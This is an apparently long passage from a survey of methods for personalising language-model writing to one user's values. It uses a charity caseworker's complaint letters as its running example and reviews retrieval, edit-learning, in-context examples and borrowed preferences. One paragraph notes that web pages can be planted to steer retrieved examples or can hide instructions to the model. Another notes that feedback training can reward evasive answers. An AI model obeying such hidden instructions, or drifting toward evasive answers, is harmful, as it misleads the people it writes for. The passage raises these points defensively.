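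The system didn't need a large archive. With 25 training emails, its score for matching the wording of the real emails was about 90% of its score with the full archive, and with 75 to 100 emails the two scores were equal. The score for overall style needed more emails to reach that point. This suggests that 35 letters could teach a small model a good deal of the caseworker's style. She could even bring back the 31 routine letters after removing the private details, because they are written in her voice and contain no bad news that she might have been evasive about.

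These results are for small models from 2024. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the whole email history of two people, and it scored close to zero on style. This seems inconsistent with the good results Cho and colleagues got from large models with only seven texts in the prompt. The two teams measured style differently, and a whole archive may also be a worse prompt than a few good examples.

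### Learning from the user's edits

The archive also grows as the caseworker edits the drafts she gets. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, an algorithm that turns such edits into short written preferences and retrieves these instead of old letters.

Suppose a client complains about a lost payment. CIPHER finds the most similar past complaints, say five, and a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one, then drafts a reply that follows it. If the caseworker changes little, CIPHER stores the merged preference with the new complaint. If she changes a lot, the model compares the two versions and writes a new preference to explain the difference. For example, the draft might open with two sentences of sympathy, and she might move the lost payment to the top. CIPHER could then store "states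 the client's loss before apologising" and use it for the next similar complaint.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. GPT-4 also simulated the user. Its hidden style preferences depended on the document's source. For example, it preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages. They measured the size of each edit by the number of tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

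On emails, the total edit distance fell by 73%, from 31,103 tokens without learning to 8,391, or from about 156 tokens per email to 42. On summaries, it fell by 31%. With a model that knew the hidden preferences, the total on emails was only 1,851 tokens. Putting five old drafts and their edits straight into the prompt barely changed the edit distance on emails, although it helped on summaries.

The email result is weaker evidence for retrieval. The notes came equally from four kinds of source, so picking past emails at random would find the right kind about 25% of the time. CIPHER's searches found it 25% to 27% of the time, so the saving can't have come from finding the right kind of email. The four hidden preferences overlapped somewhat, and CIPHER may have produced descriptions that suited all of them tolerably well. On summaries, where the searches were right 66% to 82% of the time, the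 saving was smaller.

Three people also edited 20 summaries to fit a preference the researchers had assigned. Their edits averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those by a model that knew the preference. Nobody tested CIPHER on people's own preferences.

The caseworker would also have to change CIPHER's instructions. Under them, the model infers what the user's edits reveal about "writing style and formatting" and suggests only preferences that are widely used. CIPHER might therefore take her moving the lost payment to the top as a preference for short introductions. She should instead have the model identify what she put first and what she refused to leave out. The stored preferences are in plain English, so she can read the explanation and correct it if it's wrong.

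### Learning from what the user says next

Sometimes a user replies to a draft instead of editing it, for example with "You've buried the lost payment." Kleine Buening and colleagues train a model directly on such replies, treating each one as evidence about the answer before it.

The model first answers as usual. After the user responds, the same model gets the original request again, together with the response, which the prompt labels as a future message. It doesn't write a new answer. The training program only checks how probable each token of the old answer has become:

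$$A_i = \log \frac{p(\text{token } i \mid \text{request, follow-up, earlier tokens})}{p(\text{token } i \mid \text{request, earlier tokens})}$$

Suppose the draft contains "worry" in its first line, and the follow-up lowers the probability of that word from 0.20 to 0.05. Then $A_i = \log 0.25$, or about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely there. If the probability of "payment" rises from 0.02 to 0.10, its score is about +1.61 and training makes it more likely. This is a form of self-distillation, because the model given the follow-up acts as the teacher for the same model without it.

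The personalization tests used simulated users. In the first, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the summaries. On new prompts, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. It also did at least as well as the original model did when the user's preferences were included in the original model's prompt.

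In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, who disliked things like emojis and filler praise.

All of these preferences were about style, and the judge was told to ignore factual correctness. The simulated user was also told to comment on the preference after every answer, whereas real users often change the subject or leave. Kleine Buening and colleagues show examples in which an unrelated follow-up produced almost no training signal, which suggests that changing the subject does little harm. But if the caseworker fixes a draft in her email program without telling the model, this method gets no training signal from the fix, while CIPHER could use the edit.

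The method can also treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. She might write "make this gentler, he's had an awful week" and mean it only for that client, but the model could become a little gentler with everyone. Unlike CIPHER, the method leaves no written preference for her to correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that follow-ups can reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't by itself tell good feedback from bad.

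### When the history misleads

Like Shaikh and colleagues' style tests, LaMP scores a model on how well it matches what people did, so a model that had copied the caseworker's 41 comforting letters would score well. In use, its drafts would resemble letters she wrote but wishes she hadn't. Her six held-out letters should therefore be chosen from those she endorsed rather than at random from her outbox.

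Even after careful sorting, an example that matches the topic can demonstrate the wrong value. The letters closest to a complaint about a missed visit will be about missed visits, whichever value they prioritize. One sign of this is that her drafts are candid about lost forms but evasive about visits. She could label each pair with the conflict it contains, such as "the truth will upset the client", and have the program search the labels as well as the topics.

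Old preferences can also persist. Suppose a former manager told staff never to admit fault, and the rule ended last spring. The caseworker would have to keep making the same correction, because the search would still retrieve letters from before then. CIPHER has a similar problem because it never deletes a preference and searches by similarity rather than by date. If it retrieves five preferences and keeps the most common, she may have to make the correction three times for each kind of complaint before the new preference outnumbers the old one. Self-distillation adapted quickly when Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preference after 250 interactions. Searching by date would also help, but it could exclude an old letter that is still her best.

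Leaks of private text are the most serious failure, because they harm people who never used the system. Panza's retrieval prompt instructs the model to extract specific information from old emails if it is relevant, which is useful for finding the user's own address but dangerous in an outbox full of other people's benefit claims. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues added retrieval to a fine-tuned model, its emails matched the real content less well, and they suspected that it was reusing the old emails too aggressively. The same fault in a letter to Dan Reid could reveal another family's payment date. They reduced the problem by including retrieved emails during training, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones, but they didn't count leaks.

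Placeholders prevent much of this. A program can also flag any name, number or date in a draft that appears in a retrieved letter but not in the current case. Panza runs on the user's computer, which keeps the emails away from outside companies but doesn't stop the model from mixing up two clients. CIPHER puts less old text at risk because it stores an embedding and a short preference instead of the letter.

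The clients wrote to the charity for help, so it should find out whether it may use their letters to improve its software. Gao and colleagues say that people whose edits train a system should give permission and be able to withdraw it. The same seems fair for clients. Deleting a letter from an index takes a moment, but removing its influence from a fine-tuned model generally means retraining it.

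The archive also needs protecting because someone could use it to impersonate the caseworker. Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked people who knew an author to pick out suspicious emails. They flagged 8 of the 25 emails (32%) written by a model trained on only 75 of the author's emails, and 6 of the 25 (24%) written by the author, though this is a small sample.

A new colleague has no history to retrieve examples from. LaMP includes a version meant to test new users, but they are new only to the system and already have records of their own. CIPHER starts with no preferences for a user and has to wait for the user's edits to infer them. Until then, the model could use examples from people with similar priorities.

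A user with years of email can still have no examples of one kind of request. The caseworker has 35 letters she is happy with, but none of them deals with housing law.

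## Retrieving examples from the web and public datasets

For housing law, the caseworker needs examples from outside her own sent email. Some public datasets pair prompts with responses, so a program can search them and paste the results directly into a prompt. Most of the web is raw text, which someone has to turn into prompts and responses before a model can use it as examples. Researchers have tested both kinds of source on general helpfulness, format, style and factual questions, but none of the experiments in this section fitted a model to one person's values.

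### Searching ready-made pairs

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested a simple search for examples on Llama-2 before any fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model only continues text, and it may follow a question with a list of similar questions. The examples were 9,716 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, each paired with a reply from GPT-3.5. For each new prompt, an embedding search found the closest stored prompts. Han placed these prompts and their replies before the new prompt, with the closest match last. On average, about nine pairs fit within the 3,000-token limit.

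GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 won 11.4% of the comparisons with no examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. An older Llama model of the same size, fine-tuned on about 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 76.9%.

Most of the rise came from having any examples at all. With about 11 pairs picked at random from the store, Llama-2 won 62.9%, a gain of about 51 points, and using relevant pairs added another 15 or 16. An untuned model learns from random pairs to answer questions directly, which today's chat models already do. The caseworker would be using a chat model, so the 15 or 16 points are the better guide to what a search might add, and even that may be too high.

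A store of examples also passes on the values of whoever wrote its responses. Han asked Llama-2 for a brutal roast full of swearing. The two closest prompts in the store were requests for a dirty joke and for help cursing someone, and GPT-3.5 had refused both. The next three were harmless and had ordinary answers. Llama-2 sometimes refused and sometimes insulted the user, and Han suspects that the mix of refusals and answers in the examples was the reason. The model's behavior depended on which examples happened to be closest, without anyone having decided how it should treat such requests. The responses in those examples followed the rules that OpenAI had trained into GPT-3.5.

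### Fixed examples against retrieved ones

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got better results without search. Their method, URIAL, puts the same three examples in every prompt, after a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. They rewrote the replies in the style of a polished assistant, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a short summary. In one example, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money. The reply comforts the user, suggests better ways to handle the theft and explains what is wrong with the request.

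For comparison, they also retrieved three examples for each prompt from a store of 800,000 pairs. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 1,000 prompts, 200 of which tried to provoke harmful replies. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2:

| Examples in the prompt | Helpfulness | Depth | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 2.69 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
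| Three fixed, in a plain style | 3.32 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Three retrieved | 3.98 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 4.33 |

Retrieval beat the plain fixed examples, and URIAL beat retrieval on all six scores. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from safety, which one of its three examples addressed directly. Its lead on helpfulness was only 0.24. Only URIAL had the rewritten replies and the general instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the examples were chosen. Lin and colleagues didn't try rewriting the retrieved examples in the same style. Their result shows that three well-made fixed examples can beat three examples retrieved for relevance, but not that fixed examples are better in general.

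Fixed examples also take less computation than retrieved ones. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word. If every prompt starts with the same 1,011 tokens, as URIAL's does, the computer can process them once and reuse the result, which is called prompt caching. Retrieved examples change with every query, so they have to be processed each time. The caseworker can keep most of the saving by putting her description and her best letters first, then any retrieved examples, and the new complaint last.

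### Measuring what an example does

Lin and colleagues chose their examples by hand. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured the effect of each candidate instead. An untuned model answers a query $q$ twice, once without the candidate example $c$ and once with it in the prompt. GPT-4o scores both answers on a quality $v$, such as clarity or safety, and the example's "value impact" is the average difference over a set $Q$ of queries:

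$$\text{impact}_v(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[v(\text{answer with } c) - v(\text{answer without } c)\right]$$

The "value" in this name is a score for answer quality, not a person's values. Over 50 queries, an example about making coffee in a French press raised clarity by 0.85 points but lowered engagement by 0.70. An example of refusing to write insults about a classmate, and suggesting talking to a teacher instead, raised safety by 1.95.

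GPT-4o then rewrote the 20 best general examples to make them longer, warmer and divided into an introduction, steps and a summary. Their average impact over the six qualities rose from 0.18 to 1.02. Starting from the best examples mattered much less. The best final set, two general examples and one refusal, had an average impact of 1.53, against 1.43 for a set built the same way from randomly chosen examples. The results against URIAL were mixed. RIDE averaged 4.60 against URIAL's 4.50 on Mistral 7B, 4.16 against 4.15 on Llama-2, and 3.48 against 3.51 on OLMo. GPT-4o was also the judge, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4o scoring its own style higher.

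The caseworker should borrow the measurement but not the style. Adding a warm introduction to a candid letter pushes the bad news further down, which could remove the reason she chose it. Instead of the six qualities, she could measure only whether the reply states what the client has lost before it offers any comfort. Suppose the model does this for 14 of 20 old complaints with no borrowed example, 16 with letter A in the prompt, and only 5 with letter B. The impact is then +0.10 for A and −0.45 for B. The gain from A could easily be luck, but she should reject B however well it reads.

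### Why random answers work for labels but not for values

Raw text comes without responses, but Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Z-ICL* that for some tasks a program can choose them at random. They used nine classification datasets, most of which involve labeling a short review as positive or negative.

Suppose the model has to label a review of a kettle as "great" or "terrible". Z-ICL searches a large collection of raw text for the 16 sentences most similar to the review, and replaces each with a sentence next to it in the original document. It labels each replacement "good" or "bad" at random, and puts the 16 pairs in the prompt before the review.

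Taking the neighbouring sentence and changing the label words are both meant to stop the model from copying an example's label. When the prompt contained an example identical to the new text, GPT-J, a 2021 model, repeated that example's label 90.8% of the time if the label was correct and 73.9% of the time if it was wrong. A neighbouring sentence is usually on a similar subject but matches the new text less closely. If an example is labelled "good" and the model must choose between "great" and "terrible", it can't simply copy the label.

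On the six datasets whose kind of text was in the collection, GPT-J averaged 61.0 out of 100 with no examples, 65.8 with Z-ICL and 67.9 with real, correctly labelled examples. Without the precautions it averaged 58.5, less than with no examples. On the three datasets of film reviews, which the collection lacked, Z-ICL scored 67.7, against 51.3 with no examples and 72.6 with real ones. Adding film reviews to the collection improved those results, though it grew by only 2%.

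Random labels can work here because the model has already learned what a positive review is. The examples only need to show what sort of text is coming, what form the answer takes and which answers are possible. The model has also learned what candid and comforting letters look like, but only the response in an example can show which one this user would send when a letter can't be both.

The formula behind the test of whether a user has given enough examples makes the same point. There, $P(D \mid R)$ was the probability of the demonstrations $D$ if the user's priorities were $R$. If a coin chooses between a candid reply and a comforting one, that probability is the same whatever her priorities are, and so:

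$$P(R \mid D) = P(R)$$

The examples don't change the model's original assumptions. Those assumptions are mostly right for reviews, but the caseworker is trying to change them.

Because the model copies its examples, retrieving bad ones can do harm as well as waste effort. Lyu and colleagues found that wrong labels did little harm on randomly chosen examples but a lot of harm on the examples closest to the new text, which are the ones a search returns. If the same is true of letters, the most damaging example for the caseworker would be one that closely matches the topic but puts comfort first. Rewording it wouldn't help, because it would still put comfort first.

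Lyu and colleagues didn't claim that their method works beyond classification. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the random-label test on open-ended instructions, using URIAL's examples. It concluded that examples work differently there than in more closed tasks, although it tested general answer quality rather than values.

### Turning pages into pairs

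For whole letters, a program can apply Panza's reverse instructions technique to strangers' web pages. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used it in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* to train a model called Humpback. They started with 3,200 human-written pairs of prompts and answers as seeds, and extracted 502,000 passages from web pages. They trained one model on the seeds to predict the prompt from the answer, then used it to write a prompt for every passage. They trained another on the seeds in the usual direction and used it to rate each new pair out of 5. An improved model then rated the pairs again and put 41,821 of them, about 8%, in the top band. They trained Humpback on these pairs and the seeds.

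A 7-billion-parameter model kept improving with more training pairs only when the pairs were filtered to the top-rated ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, compared with 71.8% for a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human examples.

*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses seed examples to search for documents, whereas Humpback uses them only to train a model to write and rate prompts. The user writes 8 to 32 examples of a task, each with a source text, an instruction and the right output. CRAFT then searches 383 million documents, choosing half of its results for their similarity to individual examples and half for their similarity to the average of all the examples. A model turns each retrieved document into a new example, using three of the user's examples as a guide.

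Mistral 7B answered 65.7% of a set of biology questions correctly when trained on 32 human examples, and 80.4% when trained on 25,000 examples from CRAFT. Its accuracy on medical questions rose from 39.1% to 48.0%. Starting from eight examples instead of 32 made almost no difference on three of four tasks.

For recipes, by contrast, the model got worse as the dataset grew. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the search returning less relevant pages further down the list. When they had a judge compare the dataset's answers with those of an ordinary chat model, the dataset's answers won about 40% of the time in sets of 100 or 500 examples, but 30% in the set of 25,000. Candid letters about housing mistakes are much rarer online than recipes, so the caseworker's search would probably run out of good matches within the first few dozen.

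Ziegler and colleagues also found that having Mistral write the seeds instead of a person changed accuracy on medical and commonsense questions by about one point at most. They count this as a strength, and it is one for questions with a single right answer. But the caseworker needs a method whose results depend on her examples. If anybody's seeds lead to much the same dataset, the seeds mostly specify the topic and format.

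Newer methods differ in how much of the human text they keep. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, match web documents to about 18 million prompt templates made from real people's queries, and take at least 80% of each answer directly from the document. They made over a billion pairs and trained small models on them from scratch. On a set of mostly factual questions, one of these models scored 33.0%, compared with 24.0% for a model trained on the same amount of the original text. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model draft its own answer and then revise it using the web page. In *HSS-Synth* (2026), the model writes a new answer and treats the human document as a standard to match or exceed. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) uses no seed pairs.

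Rewriting retrieved text is useful for facts because it removes menus, adverts and rambling, but it is risky for values because the model may replace the writer's priorities with its own. If the caseworker finds a letter she admires, she should keep its wording and have a model write only the prompt. A method without seeds suits her even less than rewriting, since the seeds are the only part that comes from her.

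### One search for the caseworker

Suppose a tenant, Mrs Ahmed, complains to the charity. A volunteer told her that she had 28 days to ask the council to review a decision about her housing. The limit was 21 days. She applied on day 25 and the council turned her away. The caseworker's program searches a public store with the text of the complaint and returns these results, among others:

| Result | Similarity | Topic | What it does with bad news |
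|---|---|---|---|
| A housing organisation's model reply about a missed deadline | 0.91 | Right | Sympathises and never admits a mistake |
| An advice site's guide to housing reviews | 0.87 | Right | Has none to break |
| A theatre's apology for printing the wrong date | 0.58 | Wrong | States the mistake and what it cost the customer in the first line |

The model reply reads, "We know how stressful this must be, and we're here for you. Time limits can be confusing, and we're sorry if our advice was unclear." It is kind, fluent and on topic, so a filter like Humpback's would probably rate it highly. As the closest match, it might also influence the draft more than anything else in the prompt. But it would lead the model to be vague about the charity's mistake, which Mrs Ahmed needs to know about because it may be her best argument for a late review.

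A different query might help. Han searched with the prompt alone, but CRAFT searches with the whole example, including the response, so the caseworker could search with both the complaint and one of her candid letters. She could also describe the page she wants, as Patel and colleagues do when they match documents to descriptions, with a query such as "a letter telling a client that our mistake made them miss a deadline, which says so before it apologises". That might move the theatre's letter up the list, but a standard embedding probably captures what a letter is about better than the order in which it says things, so she still has to read the results.

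None of the three pages can serve as an example of a good housing reply. The guide can go into the prompt as reference material on the law, with an instruction not to imitate it. Her letters about lost payments can show the model how to break the news. If a housing adviser then confirms that the draft gets the law right, and she confirms that it states the mistake first, the reply becomes her first genuine demonstration on housing.

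### Filters and duplicates

A program can start with simple checks on length, language and formatting. Li, Yu and colleagues, for instance, checked the share of capital letters in a page's headings. A model usually rates quality next. Patel and colleagues used a small model and kept the pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5. Before any general rating, the caseworker should check whether each letter puts the truth first, because a model that scores warm, polished answers highly may reject the blunt letters she is looking for.

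Even a few duplicates can skew a prompt. Organisations copy model letters from each other, so the four closest results may include three versions of the same letter, and three of the four examples would then reflect one writer's habits. Li, Yu and colleagues removed duplicates before writing any prompts, while Ziegler and colleagues did so afterwards, dropping any new example that was too similar to a seed or to another new example. The caseworker also needs to remove anything that matches her six held-out letters, in case the charity has published one of them.

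### Licences and planted pages

Public web pages are usually still under copyright, and countries differ on whether people may use them to train a model. Open licences also have conditions. For example, those of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, two of CRAFT's sources, require credit and require anyone who shares adapted text to use the same licence. A dataset's licence may cover the collection but not every text in it. If a commercial model wrote the responses, as in Han's store, the provider's terms may also restrict using them to train other models. The caseworker should record where each page came from, when she copied it and under what licence, so that she can remove it if someone objects. Forum posts need extra care because people describe their own evictions and debts in them.

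Anyone can also publish a page for programs to retrieve. A claims company could post well-written replies about missed housing deadlines, each of which recommends the company. One such page has little effect among 40,000 training examples, but it could be one of only four examples in a prompt. The copying that Lyu and colleagues measured suggests that a page written to match a likely complaint would have even more influence. A page can also hide instructions to the model in text that human readers don't see. A quality filter may miss both kinds of manipulation. The caseworker can avoid most of this risk by never searching the live web while drafting. A saved set of 20 letters that she has read would serve her better than millions of unchecked pages.

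### Whose norms the web contains

Web text overrepresents the people who publish most, and researchers narrow it further when they choose their sources. Li, Yu and colleagues used only English text, as did Lyu and colleagues. About half of the instructions in *FineInstructions* came from one collection of search-engine questions, and another 27% came from Reddit.

Published replies to complaints probably admit fault too rarely for the caseworker's purposes, because many come from organisations whose lawyers and press officers have good reasons not to admit it. If so, a large sample of them would pull her model towards sympathy and vagueness, even if every letter was well written. Collecting more letters from the same kinds of organisation wouldn't correct this. A user who considers it cruel to open with bad news might have the opposite problem if English-language business advice keeps recommending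 it.

She could correct for the skew if she knew who wrote each letter and what they cared about, but web pages rarely include that information. Some datasets record who made each judgment, so she can look for people who share her priorities.

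## Borrowing examples from other people

Online shops recommend books to a customer by looking at what similar customers bought, a technique called collaborative filtering. When a user can't supply demonstrations, a program can apply the same idea by finding people who resemble her and using their examples, or their judgements of examples, instead. This works only if people who are similar in the data the program has are also similar in ways the data doesn't cover.

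That assumption is safer for some kinds of similarity than for others. If a colleague has agreed with the caseworker about lost forms and missed visits, he will probably agree with her about missed housing deadlines, because all three involve deciding how to admit a mistake. A stranger of her age, sex and education is a much less reliable guide. Much of the research still matches people by demographic group, probably because surveys routinely record demographics.

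### Judgements from a group

A topic search can return an example that reveals nothing about what people care about. *Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a search that also considers how a group of people judged each example. For each prompt, its "scenario bank" holds five responses that follow different strategies, along with ratings from 1 to 5 of how appropriate each response is. The bank keeps each person's ratings separate instead of averaging them. The pattern of ratings may show when two groups both value honesty and respect but disagree about which matters more.

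SPICA calculates two measures from the ratings. Stability is high when members of the group agree with each other, and contrast is high when they strongly prefer some responses to others. If $r_p(x,y)$ is person $p$'s rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then:

$$\text{stability}(x) = -\,\text{average over } y \text{ of } \operatorname{Var}_p\left[r_p(x,y)\right]$$

$$\text{contrast}(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \operatorname{Var}_y\left[r_p(x,y)\right]$$

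$\operatorname{Var}_p$ is the variance between people and $\operatorname{Var}_y$ the variance between responses. Suppose three of the caseworker's colleagues rate two replies to each of three old letters:

| Letter | Candid reply | Comforting reply | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost payment | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Missed visit | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 5 | −2.67 | 2.67 |
| Opening hours | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

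The lost payment is the best example of what this group wants. Its members disagree about the missed visit, and none of them minds which reply goes to the person asking about opening hours.

SPICA then combines both measures with $d$, the distance in topic between the new prompt and the stored one:

$$\text{predicted mismatch} = w_d\,d + w_s\,\text{stability} + w_c\,\text{contrast} + c$$

A regression sets the weights for each group to predict how much the group's ratings of the stored responses will differ from its ratings of the same kinds of response to the new prompt. The program retrieves the scenarios with the lowest predicted mismatch. For the non-religious groups in the experiment, a closer topic sometimes increased the predicted mismatch.

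Chen and colleagues tried four ways of putting the retrieved scenarios into a prompt. The prompt showed the group's favourite response, either alone or with its least favourite, and either gave the responses in full or described their strategies. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showing both responses in full worked best. This suggests that the prompt could include one of the 41 comforting letters that the caseworker rejected, clearly labelled as a bad reply, next to a candid letter.

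### How the groups fared

The test concerned values, though of groups and not individuals. The groups were religious and non-religious Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The 544 people who rated the bank judged replies to prompts about values or controversial subjects, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models. Other members of each group then rated GPT-4o's new answers. The table gives the change in their average rating, on the five-point scale, compared with answers written without examples:

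| Group | Examples chosen by topic | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

With topic search, both Republican groups preferred the answers written without examples, even though the examples reflected their own group's ratings. SPICA improved on topic search by 0.16 points for each Republican group, while Democrats did slightly worse with SPICA. The gain was just significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) and just short of significant for religious Republicans (p = 0.051), which is weak evidence when there are four groups to test. Across all four groups, no method was significantly better than the others. Llama 3 8B barely benefited from examples.

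The bank also had ratings from only two members of each group per scenario, so "stability" depended only on whether two people agreed. A larger bank might show a clearer benefit. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating their experiment as an endorsement of grouping people by politics and religion, which they chose partly because such participants were easy to recruit.

### Values from survey respondents

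Surveys offer many more people to borrow from. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) presents a dataset for testing models, drawn from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, and reports that this wave covered 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. Of the survey's 290 questions, 259 cover subjects such as social norms, trust and economic values, and the other 31 record facts such as age, religion and income.

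In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) use a model to summarise each respondent's values. Given a new person's demographic features, their system retrieves summaries of people with similar features, reranks them, and puts the most relevant few into the prompt. For the caseworker, the first search might find summaries of 100 women of about her age and education in her country, and the system would keep perhaps five after reranking.

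Two older approaches are role assignment, which tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person, and few-shot prompting with a fixed set of examples. Seo and colleagues argue that both rely too heavily on the model's existing assumptions about a culture. They report that ValuesRAG consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with on six regional datasets. Summaries of real people probably contain more information than a label such as "a British woman of 45".

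However, a summary of values isn't a demonstration. The model might learn from it that women like the caseworker tend to trust strangers, but the summary contains no reply to a complaint. Survey questions also leave out most of the context of a real decision, and people don't always act as they tell interviewers they would. ValuesRAG could give the caseworker's model some background, but not an example of how to tell Mrs Ahmed that the charity made her miss a deadline.

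### Filling the gaps in a thin record

Some users' records lack the information that the current request depends on. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps one facet at a time. A facet is an aspect of a person, such as tone or taste in genres.

CoPersona groups users with similar histories and asks a language model which facets best separate the groups. A model then summarises each user on each facet, adds up to two quotations, and labels the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong. CoPersona links each user to the most similar people on each facet, producing a graph with one layer per facet. A user can borrow from one person for tone and from another for genre.

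The neighbours' summaries and quotations go into the prompt with some of the user's own records. A second part of the system works with embeddings. Leaving out a trained transformation, it estimates each facet like this:

$$\text{facet} = \gamma \times \text{own embedding} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{neighbours' average}$$

The better the evidence about the user, the closer $\gamma$ is to 1. Suppose the charity's newest employee has sent 12 routine letters. They show his tone well but contain no bad news, so $\gamma$ might be 0.9 for tone and 0.1 for candour. The estimate of his candour would then come almost entirely from people who resemble him in other ways. Borrowing from them seems reasonable for related writing habits, but two people who both write short, friendly sentences can disagree completely about when to admit a mistake.

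The tests used Amazon reviews, so they say something about style and taste but not about moral values. A 7-billion-parameter model had to reproduce a review, given the product, the rating and the review's title. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for the three categories with the thinnest records:

| Category | Past reviews per user | No personalisation | Own reviews retrieved | CoPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
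| Video games | 15 | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.293 |
| Sports and outdoors | 18 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 0.300 |
| Musical instruments | 12 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

Borrowing added nothing for musical instruments, where people have the fewest reviews and it should have helped most. It also scored lower there than retrieving the user's own reviews on METEOR, another measure of wording (0.176 against 0.216). Even these users had far more examples than the caseworker's two letters. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on reviews, which simple retrieval doesn't involve, so some of the gain in the other two categories may have come from the training.

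In a further test on book reviews, removing the neighbours' text lowered the score from 0.395 to 0.382. Choosing the user's own reviews by date instead of topic raised it from 0.395 to 0.406, a change almost as large. This suggests trying a better selection of the user's own reviews first, since that is simpler than borrowing text.

### Starting from what users share

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, borrow from other people without retrieving anything they wrote. Their method uses meta-learning, which means training a model to be a good starting point for further learning. The model in question is a reward model, which scores responses by how well they suit a user. Each user's score is a weighted sum:

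$$r_u = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2$$

All users share the scoring functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, but each has their own weights. During training, the program repeatedly treats a known user as new. It adjusts the shared starting weights using a tenth of that user's preference pairs and tests the result on the rest. Then it changes the starting weights and the scoring functions so that the next adjustment will work better. Users whose preferences it predicts badly count for more, because otherwise the starting weights would mostly suit the majority.

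Suppose $\phi_1$ measures candour and $\phi_2$ comfort, although the real functions have no such labels. A candid reply scores 0.9 and 0.3 on them, and a comforting one 0.2 and 0.8. With starting weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the candid reply gets a total of 0.54 and the comforting one 0.56. The caseworker then marks the candid reply as better. One training step of size 0.4 on this single preference pair changes the weights to about 0.54 and 0.50. The totals become 0.64 and 0.51, which reverses the ranking.

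The measured gains are small. On PRISM, which mixes preferences about values and style, the model had about three conversations from each new user to learn from, and it predicted which response the user preferred 65.2% of the time. The best rival method reached 64.5%, a single model for all users reached 64.2%, and guessing would get 50%. Some of the lead came from a newer underlying model. With the model most rivals used, the method scored 64.9%.

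With that same underlying model and 50 preference pairs from each new user, the method predicted which summaries of Reddit posts users preferred with 69.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for one model for everybody. Accuracy was 37.9% for the tenth of new PRISM users it served worst, although a group chosen for its low scores will always include some people who were just unlucky. Cai and colleagues tested predictions, not written replies. Training such a model requires preference pairs from many people, so a company with many users could do it but a small charity couldn't.

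### Stereotype or starting point

Matching by demographic group treats a person as a typical member of a category. If 60% of women in the caseworker's age group want comfort first, a model that goes by the majority will be wrong about the other 40%. It will also keep getting the same people wrong, which makes its mistakes harder to dismiss as noise.

There is evidence that models learn this kind of stereotype. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a person by facts such as country, sex, age, class and education. Training brought the models' answers closer to those of real respondents but removed most of the differences between countries. Real people's answers differed between countries by 37.9 on one scale. The original models' answers differed by between 17.5 and 31.2, and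 every fine-tuned model's answers differed by less than 11.

This follows partly from the task. A model that must give one answer for each description, and is scored on matching a real person, does best by giving the group's most common answer. ValuesRAG doesn't have to collapse to that answer, since it leaves the model's weights unchanged and can show the model several people who disagree. But Seo and colleagues support their claim that it avoids stereotypes with only two case studies.

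Defenders of demographic matching usually say that it only provides a starting point, which the user's own examples will correct. How good a starting point it is depends on how much the demographic facts reveal about the user. One participant in *PRISM-X* (2026) was a retired man aged between 55 and 64 who had a vocational education and had never married. He said he valued people working together and believed they were stronger in unity, which nothing in those facts would have suggested.

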